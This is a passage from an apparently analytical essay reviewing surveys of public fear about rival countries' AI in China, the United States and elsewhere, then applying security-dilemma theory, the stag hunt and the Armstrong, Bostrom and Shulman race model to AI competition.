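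In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, China's two most prestigious. Some 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 17% thought it could threaten the human race. Yet 31% worried about its effects on their own lives, and 49% were largely unworried. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults the same question in 2023, 72% worried little or not at all. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because students expecting to enter the job market may have more reason to worry. Still, the student survey shows that people can think AI will be good for society and worry about how it will affect them personally.

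Corvino and Li also asked whether students agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Of those surveyed, 60.7% disagreed, 25.7% agreed and 13.6% were neutral or unsure. The wording makes the majority stronger evidence, because people who tend to agree with any statement would have agreed with this one. But some students may have disagreed because they doubted that anyone could develop AI safely, even with cooperation. Others may have known that Beijing also says it prefers cooperation. The survey was anonymous, but to receive a payment of up to 20 yuan, students had to give their IDs on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

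The students' greatest concern was surveillance and loss of privacy, which 27% ranked first. They could also choose misinformation, inequality, bias, political tension, human extinction and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Political tension came fourth when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings. No option mentioned a foreign government using AI against China, so students who feared that could express it only indirectly. The students also answered before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, and China's AI companies looked further behind then. Elite students in Beijing are also not typical of the country.

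Low worry in polls may also hide a different fear, that of being left behind. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces Chinese enthusiasm for AI to the 1990s, when the state dismantled much of its old industry and tens of millions of workers lost their jobs. People learned that change was unstoppable and that those who failed to adapt would get little help. Many now hurry to adopt each new technology as if it were the last bus out of town. In 2023, over 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, some of them terrified of becoming obsolete. Someone with this fear can tell a pollster that AI brings more benefits than harms and mean that they are afraid to miss it. The essay argues that most survey questions offer choices too simple to distinguish enthusiasm from anxiety.

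People also fear that China as a whole will fall behind. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers defeated and humiliated China as a result. The lesson is summed up in a maxim that Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten". People who grew up with this lesson fear American AI because it might leave China weak. That fear could lead them to support an AI race even if they aren't afraid of the technology itself and don't expect an attack soon. However, the essay bases this argument on history and culture, and cites no survey showing how many people connect the maxim with AI.

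### Containment or attack?

People in China may worry more about the United States holding back their technology than about it attacking them with AI. The 10-point gap in the CISS survey between a technological blockade and AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields fits this interpretation, as does the 79% who believe the United States is trying to contain China. These priorities would be reasonable, since the United States already restricts chip sales to China, while an attack with AI is still hypothetical.

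But none of these surveys offers an American AI attack as an answer, so their results would look much the same if fear of one were widespread. People do choose attacks when a list includes them. Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), based on polling a year before that for the 2026 edition, put the United States and an aggressor's use of biological weapons and of nuclear weapons among Chinese respondents' top risks. No other country in the index had any of these among its top risks. By November 2025, after a year of rising tariffs, trade wars and a pandemic had taken second and third place. Chinese respondents' fears seem to shift with events, so a calm result from 2025 is a poor guide to what they would say after an incident involving AI.

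The answers about Taiwan probably reflect some fear of American military AI. CISS separately consulted dozens of senior Chinese security experts about the risks facing the country in 2026. They ranked tension in the Taiwan Strait first, technological decoupling from the United States third and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth. For the cyberattacks, they listed "multiple actors" and did not single out the United States. But in discussing Taiwan, they warned that American forces might deploy "intelligent unmanned weapons systems" nearby, which would raise the risk of escalation. Members of the public may also see American AI as one part of a possible war over Taiwan, but the experts follow weapons programmes as part of their work, so their views can't be taken as the public's.

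The two fears may not be separate. People who believe that weak countries get beaten have reason to see a chip blockade as a first step towards defeat, so they would fear containment partly because an attack might follow. Many people in China are known to resent and fear American containment, but it is unknown whether they fear American AI less. The CISS ranking can't settle this, because the blockade item specified China as the target and the AI item specified no one.

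An inexpensive survey experiment could settle whether people in China fear American chip restrictions more than an American attack using AI. Pollsters would ask a random half of respondents to rate the threat from "American limits on the sale of AI chips to China" and the other half to rate the threat from "American use of AI to attack China". Both phrases describe the United States harming China, so a difference between the two groups' ratings would reflect which kind of harm people fear more.

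## What do people in other countries fear?

People outside the United States and China are unlikely to see their own country lead in AI, but American or Chinese AI could still harm them or help draw them into a war. The most detailed evidence on how they see military AI is a nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Besides the two rivals, it covered Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Taiwan. Ipsos, a polling firm, questioned 1,000 internet users in each country between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

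Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In three of them, AI does not kill anyone directly. It finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, it picks out possible targets for air strikes, suggests attacks during combat, or runs a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In each group, human control decreases from the first use to the last.

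### How much military AI do people accept?

The table gives average ratings on the seven-point scale. "Hawkishness" is the researchers' measure of how willing people are to see their country use military force.

| Country | All six uses | Weapon acting without humans | Belief in AI's benefits | Hawkishness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
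| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.27 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.80 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Britain | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.94 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people in all nine countries leaned towards accepting military AI. The only average below the midpoint was Britain's rating of the weapon that acts without humans.

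Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. This is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of a weapon that makes such decisions on its own, which even Germans rated at 4.15. The wording may explain the conflict. The question described a "defence system" on a battlefield, which could have made people think of shooting down missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would object more to a weapon built for attack.

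The order of the countries is not very important because only about 5% of the variation in support lies between them. Two Germans picked at random will usually disagree by more than the average German and the average Chinese respondent do. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Women, older people and those with less education were more likely to rate none of them.

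### Which attitudes go with support?

The researchers compared support for military AI among people in the same country who differed on one attitude but matched on the others and on age, gender and education. Belief in AI's benefits had the strongest link to support. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, while each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more.

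The link between perceived risk and support, which surprised the researchers, is much weaker, at 0.10 points of support for each point of risk. Two people three points apart on risk would differ by 0.3 points in support, compared with about 1.35 points if they were three points apart on benefits.

The researchers think some people may see military AI as necessary because they expect other states to use it. Or people who think AI matters a great deal may rate its risks, benefits and military uses all highly. Some respondents may also tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. That would help explain a second surprising result, that confidence in international rules also went with more support, again by 0.10 points. The comparison matches people on their other answers, which removes some of the effect of this habit but probably not all of it.

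A correlation like this shows that the people who worry about AI are often the same people who accept its military use. This counts against the idea that anyone who fears the technology will want to keep it out of the armed forces, but it can't show that the worry causes the acceptance. Someone who follows the war in Ukraine may learn from the same news reports that AI is dangerous and that armies find it useful. The four questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity. None mentioned a foreign country, so the result concerns fear of AI in general, not fear of a rival's AI.

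Another set of questions came closer to measuring fear of a rival by asking respondents how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. The link is weak, because support was only about 0.05 points higher for each point less that people trusted Russia, which makes a difference of 0.3 points between complete trust and complete distrust. In France and Britain there was no clear link. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they looked at 27 combinations of country and power, so one or two of the links they found could be due to chance.

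Trust in China made no clear difference to support for military AI in any of the nine countries. This fits poorly with the idea that fear of the leading AI powers creates demand for military AI, since China is one of the two leading powers and Russia is not. Europeans may be thinking about who could invade them rather than who has the best models. Support can also come from trust. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were slightly more supportive of military AI, and for the British that means trusting an ally.

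### Finland and Taiwan

Finland and Taiwan are the best test of whether fear of a dangerous neighbour is enough to make a country embrace military AI, because each is next to the power it has most reason to fear. Finland has a long border with Russia, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Taiwan comes second in the table but Finland comes second to last, which suggests that fear alone is not enough.

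The difference in support between Taiwan and Finland probably has more to do with attitudes to AI than with their neighbours. Taiwanese respondents scored 0.89 points higher than Finns on belief in AI's benefits, the widest gap between the two on any attitude that strongly predicts support. Within countries, each extra point on that belief goes with about 0.45 points more support. If the same link holds between countries, the gap in belief would account for about 0.4 of the 0.51 points between them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives its people a reason to think well of the technology.

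Trust in the neighbour doesn't explain the ranking either. Finns rated their trust in Russia at 1.79 out of 7, the lowest rating any country gave any power. Taiwanese respondents gave China 2.85, slightly above the British, French and German averages, even though China threatens Taiwan with invasion. The Taiwanese average includes voters from all the main parties, which disagree about how to deal with Beijing.

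Within Finland, people who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more. Within Taiwan, distrust of China was also associated with more support, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These comparisons are poorly suited to measuring the effect of a fear that nearly everyone shares. If almost all Finns distrust Russia, there are few trusting Finns to compare them with, so the figures would barely show the effect even if distrust raised support across the whole country.

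Taiwanese respondents also agreed more than any others that the use of military force cannot be justified, averaging 5.48. Yet they averaged 5.31 on the statement that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Perhaps they rejected force except in self-defense. A public with these views could want military AI for defense without wanting to win an AI race.

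### China in front, but short of trust

Many people outside the United States and China think China is winning the AI race. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on the Public First poll, which did not include China. The United States, Japan, India and Vietnam were the only countries polled where people saw America as the leader in AI. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

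China probably did not win an outright majority in all 11 of the other countries. The Next Web describes "a clear majority" in each, but *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that at least 40% chose China in Canada, Britain and France, which would be a strange way to describe a majority. More likely, China beat the United States there while many people chose neither.

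The belief that China leads did not make people trust its models. Chen reports net trust, the share who trust a country's AI models minus the share who distrust them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16 and China tenth with −8. Japan's models are far from the strongest, so people weren't rating ability. But the poll doesn't show why people distrusted China's models. A person who rejects a Chinese chatbot may fear the Chinese government, dislike its censorship or worry about where their messages go.

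Nineteen percent of people outside the United States distrusted American models. People trusted models from their own country most, The Next Web reports, and more than three quarters said it was important to keep their data in the country. Those answers suggest that people are uneasy about depending on any foreign power's AI, even a friendly one's.

### Where is AI itself a worry?

Fear of AI itself also varies by country. Morning Consult asks people each month whether AI is a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country, and combines the answers into one score per country. Its report *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on interviews from that spring and covers 19 countries. The United States had the second-highest score and China the second-lowest. People in rich countries were generally more worried than people in poorer ones, though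 South Africa was among the most fearful countries, and people in Japan and South Korea were less worried than those in Europe and North America.

The question doesn't mention an attacker, and Morning Consult suspects that people in rich countries are more worried because AI threatens office work. Countries with less trust in technology companies also had higher scores, which fits a domestic worry better than fear of a foreign army. The firm warns that people in China may answer confidently when asked about threats to their country. But Jungherr and colleagues asked about risk without mentioning threats to China, and Chinese respondents still had the lowest average of the nine countries, at 4.56, while French respondents had the highest, at 5.43.

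Newer polls show a similar divide. Gallup found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, but high levels of worry in Western ones (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts Britain in an anxious English-speaking group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. In 2026, only 29% of Britons said that products using AI excited them, compared with an average of 51% across 32 countries. But Pew found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in another set of 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

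*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Respondents said which kinds of story about military AI they knew and which had influenced them. In all four countries, the most familiar and most influential story was that AI provides smarter weapons that can attack or protect. The story of machines that overthrow their makers came second in influence everywhere except Japan.

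Respondents could also describe in their own words what these stories leave out. The French wrote about humans losing control and about malicious use. Indians were more hopeful, and some thought AI would help their army protect them. In Japan, 43% said they did not know, and several others objected to war. Americans worried about AI in the wrong hands and about malfunctions, but did not mention China or any other state. This omission is only weak evidence that they did not fear a rival's AI, because the question was about films and books. But it does show that people asked about AI weapons do not automatically think of a foreign enemy.

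Earlier Ipsos polls, which Bode and colleagues cite, found similar national differences. In 2020, India was the only country surveyed where a majority (56%) favoured autonomous weapons, while 59% of respondents in Japan and 55% in the United States opposed them.

### One power, both, or the race?

In Europe, the evidence points to distrust of both powers. On Jungherr and colleagues' scale, Germans gave the United States and China 2.6 each for behaving responsibly, and the British gave them 2.9 and 2.7. Spaniards trusted China more, giving it 3.6 and the United States 3.1. Even Chinese respondents gave the United States 3.2, slightly above its average rating in each of the six European countries, while Americans gave China 2.9. Australia, another American ally, is similar. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), 68% of Australians had little or no trust in the United States to act responsibly,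 and 72% had little or none in China.

The United States has a clearer advantage over China on AI than on these questions about general conduct. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. The National (2025) reports that a median of 60% did not trust China, and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives 48% for the United States. Trust in a regulator is only a rough guide to fear, since people can think a government is incompetent without expecting it to attack them.

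That American advantage does not hold everywhere. When Pew repeated the question in 37 places in 2026, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). General opinion has also shifted toward China. Associated Press' *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026) attributes China's new lead to both better views of China and worse views of the United States. A Pakistani and a Finn who both fear "foreign AI" may therefore have different countries in mind.

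No published poll appears to have asked people in these countries whether they fear the race itself, meaning the chance that two powers in a hurry will cause an accident or a war that harms everyone else. The nearest result comes from Public First's list of worries for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns, more than chose geopolitical rivalries. But AI and rivalry were separate items on the list, so someone afraid of an AI race could have chosen either one.

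People outside the two countries have few alternatives to the rivals' AI products, whatever their fears. Most people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

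## What does security-dilemma theory predict?

Polls show that many people fear a rival country, but not what that fear leads to. Security-dilemma theory addresses that question. The political scientist John Herz set it out in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield published a very similar idea a year later.

Herz began with the fact that no authority above states protects them. Each has to guard against attack by itself, which produces the security dilemma even if none wants a war. Butterfield called the suspicion behind this "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this fear, while Herz did not accept that it was inescapable. If Butterfield was right, helping citizens see how their country looks from the other side would change very little.

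### Why defence looks like offence

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) set out the conditions that make the dilemma more or less dangerous. He notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but most of what a state does to protect itself could also hurt its neighbours. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do so could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British called it an offensive weapon, often overlooking that their own fleet already threatened German trade and colonies.

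Jervis wrote in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that states seeking to defend themselves "get too much and too little" (quoted in Wright, 2021, *Tribalism Among Nations*). They get too much because they become able to attack, and too little because others arm in response.

The same problem arises with AI. A model that searches American software for weaknesses to fix can also search Chinese software for weaknesses to exploit. A Chinese official who sees the United States buying chips for cyber defence cannot tell from the chips how the Pentagon will use them. Even if the official read today's American intentions correctly, a new president could use the same system differently. As Wright explains, Jervis thought that an arms spiral could develop for this reason even if every government saw the others clearly.

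### Jervis's four cases

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether observers can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. The two conditions produce four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
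|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis uses two measures of whether attack or defence has the advantage. The first, which matters most for arms races, is how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper than attack, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. The second, which matters most in a crisis, is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait.

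Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Most of history fits the case where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Fortresses favour defenders, but the armies behind them can usually advance. Jervis's example of the doubly stable case is two superpowers that rely on submarine-launched missiles. He considered these missiles too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they cannot sink the other side's submarines. Each side could therefore build more of them without giving its rival a reason to respond. If navies became very good at hunting submarines, the superpowers would move to the less stable case where attack has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces can still be told apart.

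In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but leaders expected a short war that whoever moved first would win. Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable if they had understood their weapons. Security-dilemma theory therefore has to account for what people believe about a technology as well as what it can do, so public opinion about AI could matter.

### Where does AI belong?

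Military and civilian AI are mostly hard to tell apart, because the same chips can train a model that designs vaccines and one that plans air strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about which is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

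Some uses of AI look clearly defensive, such as software that repairs security holes, and several writers want developers to concentrate on AI that favours defenders. Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance this way. Jervis's work on nuclear weapons gives a reason for doubt. When peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, a shield over one side's cities is an offensive weapon, because it would allow that side to strike without fearing retaliation. An AI-guided missile shield would therefore alarm the country whose missiles it could stop, even though it would reassure the people it protected.

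Analysts disagree more about whether AI favours attackers. Some expect it to help states or terrorists invent biological weapons. Others worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike tempting. AI systems might also improve their successors so quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", that one country gains a decisive lead before anyone can respond. In that case, building the technology first would be much like striking first.

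The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks on nuclear forces, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead quickly. AI can also strengthen cyber defences, though it is a powerful tool for breaching them. Rendall and colleagues, who report these arguments, do not claim to know who is right, but they point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

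AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table for most purposes. Which column it belongs in is unsettled and probably differs by use. An advantage for attackers in biology would not imply one in drone warfare. If publics and leaders come to believe that AI favours attackers, they may act as if they were in the doubly dangerous case, whether or not they are.

### The same fear, opposite policies

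People who are equally afraid of Chinese AI can want opposite policies, depending on what they think causes conflict. In the spiral model, hostility grows because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. In the deterrence model, aggressors start conflicts when they see weakness, so firmness keeps the peace.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's 1976 book, describes the central mistake in each model. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, the state makes concessions with the same hope. The rival decides that threats work, demands more and ignores later warnings, until it goes too far and starts a war.

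The two models imply opposite policies on American chip export controls. If China wants advanced chips mainly because it fears American power, tighter controls would confirm the widespread Chinese belief that the United States wants to hold China back, and Beijing would put more money into its own chips and military AI. But if China wants the chips to dominate its neighbours, looser controls would help it do so and teach it that pressure works. An American who fears Chinese AI could reasonably support either policy, depending on what they think China wants.

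This is why Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes the disagreement between the spiral and deterrence models as one about states' intentions rather than about theory. He associates the spiral model with the First World War and deterrence with the Second, though he warns that neither war fits its model exactly. Pollsters can ask about intentions. A mid-1970s survey mentioned in Jervis's 1978 article found that 36% of American military officers considered the Soviet Union's motives primarily defensive. Pollsters would learn more about which policies people should favour by asking the same question about China's AI programme than by asking again how threatening China is.

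MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions that determine whether firmness or concessions are safer. Firmness works best against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state treats any concession as weakness. Concessions are also riskier when the other state is strong, because it will assume that its strength won them, and when they would increase its power. The last two conditions favour firmness towards China on chips, because China is strong and more chips would allow it to train and run more AI.

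It is harder to say whether China is an aggressor. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson doubts that either China or the United States has purely defensive aims. He still wants American officials to ask how each new base, tariff or arms sale affects China's view of American intentions, and how far China's own moves are responses to American ones. The scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call this habit "security dilemma sensibility". It requires officials to count the rival's reaction among a policy's drawbacks, but not to believe that the rival is harmless.

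Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume everyone else knows it too. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson expected China to stay out of the Korean War as American troops approached its border, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China intervened, American leaders could explain it only as hostility. People also notice threats more than cooperation, since a new missile gets more news coverage than a quiet withdrawal of troops.

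Voters may reason as Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, did about the Soviet Union. Perle said that when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. This argument assumes that a peaceful rival would not react to the build-up.

Hostility can grow on both sides because two countries' goals conflict, so its growth does not prove that the spiral model is right. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s as each answered the other's moves, and it ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that these exchanges mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan wanted to dominate China and the United States would rather fight than allow it. If polls showed American and Chinese fears rising together,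 either a spiral or a conflict of goals could explain the rise.

A spiral can also be rational. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states that want only security can still end up competing. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, as distinct from tragic spirals, which come from real competition for security. Better information could help if Americans and Chinese misjudge each other, but if their fears are well founded, only a change in their situation will help, such as a reliable way to check what the other side is building.

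### Two countries hunting a stag

The stag hunt, a game Jervis takes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, shows how much restraint depends on trust. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so the hunt fails only if someone doubts the others will stay.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race in AI or to hold back, and score the results as follows.

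| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. If a country thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, it races, even though it would prefer that neither country did.

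Now suppose people come to believe that a rival with a lead would use AI as a weapon against them. Being the only one to hold back is then worse, say −2 instead of 0. Holding back is now worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2, and the threshold rises to 4/5. A country that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back would have held back before but now races, even though its estimate hasn't changed. Similarly, a hunter who will starve without a meal today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Jervis regards this fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

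In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be for the United States to hold back while the Soviet Union went ahead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Apart from its effect on the threshold, fear can also reduce *p* itself, since people who see a country as hostile expect it to cheat. If the threshold rises from 67% to 80% while *p* falls from 70% to 50%, restoring *p* to 70% would still leave it below the threshold.

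Fear of the race has the opposite effect. If people think racing could cause a war or a loss of control over AI, the score when both countries race might fall from 2 to 1. If holding back alone again scores 0, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If people have both fears, holding back alone scores −2, a mutual race scores 1, and the threshold is 3/4. In this example, the fear of the rival outweighs the fear of the race, but other numbers would reverse the result. A poll that measures only whether people see AI as a threat can't separate the two fears, which move the threshold in opposite directions.

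Governments can make restraint easier even while they remain rivals. Jervis suggests inspections, which give early warning of cheating, and splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once. These measures reduce how much a side loses if it alone holds back, and give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back too.

None of this works if winning the race is better than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation requires more than trust: it depends on repeated play or on an agreement that removes the option of racing. Whether AI is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what the winner gets. A key issue for Rendall and colleagues, who cite a 2025 RAND report on the prisoner's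 dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence, is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

### How a race reduces safety

In the stag hunt, countries either race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Each team's score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

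A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's win would be. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets it win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also its chance of success and so the value of winning. The follower stays out of the contest if

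*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore find that the leader can maintain a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. If the leader were more careful, the follower would take the risk of overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader can maintain safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If enmity doubles to 0.5, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. At that level, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, because letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, and overtaking with safety of just under 0.2 is worth no more.

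Fear can increase enmity and make the lead look smaller, as when Americans tell Pew that China is ahead. If enmity doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the lead both sides perceive halves from 0.2 to 0.1, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But *d* and *e* describe the teams that build AI and choose the precautions, so public fear changes them only if those teams share it or respond to it.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the condition above includes only the follower's, so the leader's safety depends on how much the team behind it dreads losing. As long as American companies lead, how Chinese decision-makers feel about an American victory therefore matters more in the model than how Americans feel about a Chinese one. American fear would limit safety instead if China took the lead, or if American leaders wrongly believed that it had.

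### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's ability is random. The table gives the results of their formulas for two teams whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With this range, the largest possible lead equals what a team gains by abandoning all precautions.

| Enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
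|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The chance of disaster never falls as enmity rises, and it is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. Published tests that show Chinese models a few months behind American ones could therefore add to the danger, although the same tests might help two governments check that each is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues similarly note that keeping abilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

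Adding teams usually raises the risk. When enmity is 0.5 and all abilities are known, the average risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. Merging teams would reduce the risk in this version of the model. A contest between two countries may involve many more than two teams, since China alone has dozens of AI companies. But when each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can sometimes make the outcome safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

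### What complicates the model

The formula *d*/*e* gives some support to people who want their country to race, since a bigger lead allows more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for the United States in 2024, saying that a healthy lead would allow extra time for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack or sabotage the American programme before it succeeded, and that an American government that cared little about safety might not use the lead for that purpose. Armstrong and colleagues leave both possibilities out of their model, where nobody can start a war and every team fully understands the danger. The lead may also not grow if both countries speed up.

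Enmity might also be greater than 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them outside the model. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think this way, as Americans did when they said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

On the other hand, losing control of AI would harm everyone, so rivals have a reason to help each other avoid it. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think countries could similarly share solutions to AI safety problems. To illustrate the possible effect, suppose we change the model so that better methods halve the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. The follower then has to give up twice as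 much safety as before to overtake the leader, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to 2*d*/*e*. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, even though neither side trusts the other more than before.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether a race to superintelligence is under way. They see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to it, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They think talk of a race could still push China into one. In the stag hunt, a country that hears its rival announce a race has good reason to lower its estimate of *p*.

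### Three predictions

**Arms-race pressure.** People should become more willing to build AI faster and accept more risk when they learn that a rival is gaining on their country in AI, or when they come to see the rival as more hostile. The effect should be strongest among people who think that AI favours attackers and that a rival's victory would be a disaster. A survey experiment can test this by varying what people read about the rival's progress. The prediction fails if people don't react, or if they ask for better-protected power grids and hospitals instead of faster AI development. A positive result would not confirm the spiral model, because people who believe in deterrence also want to build when a rival gets stronger. The spiral model also requires the rival's public to react the same way to steps meant as defence.

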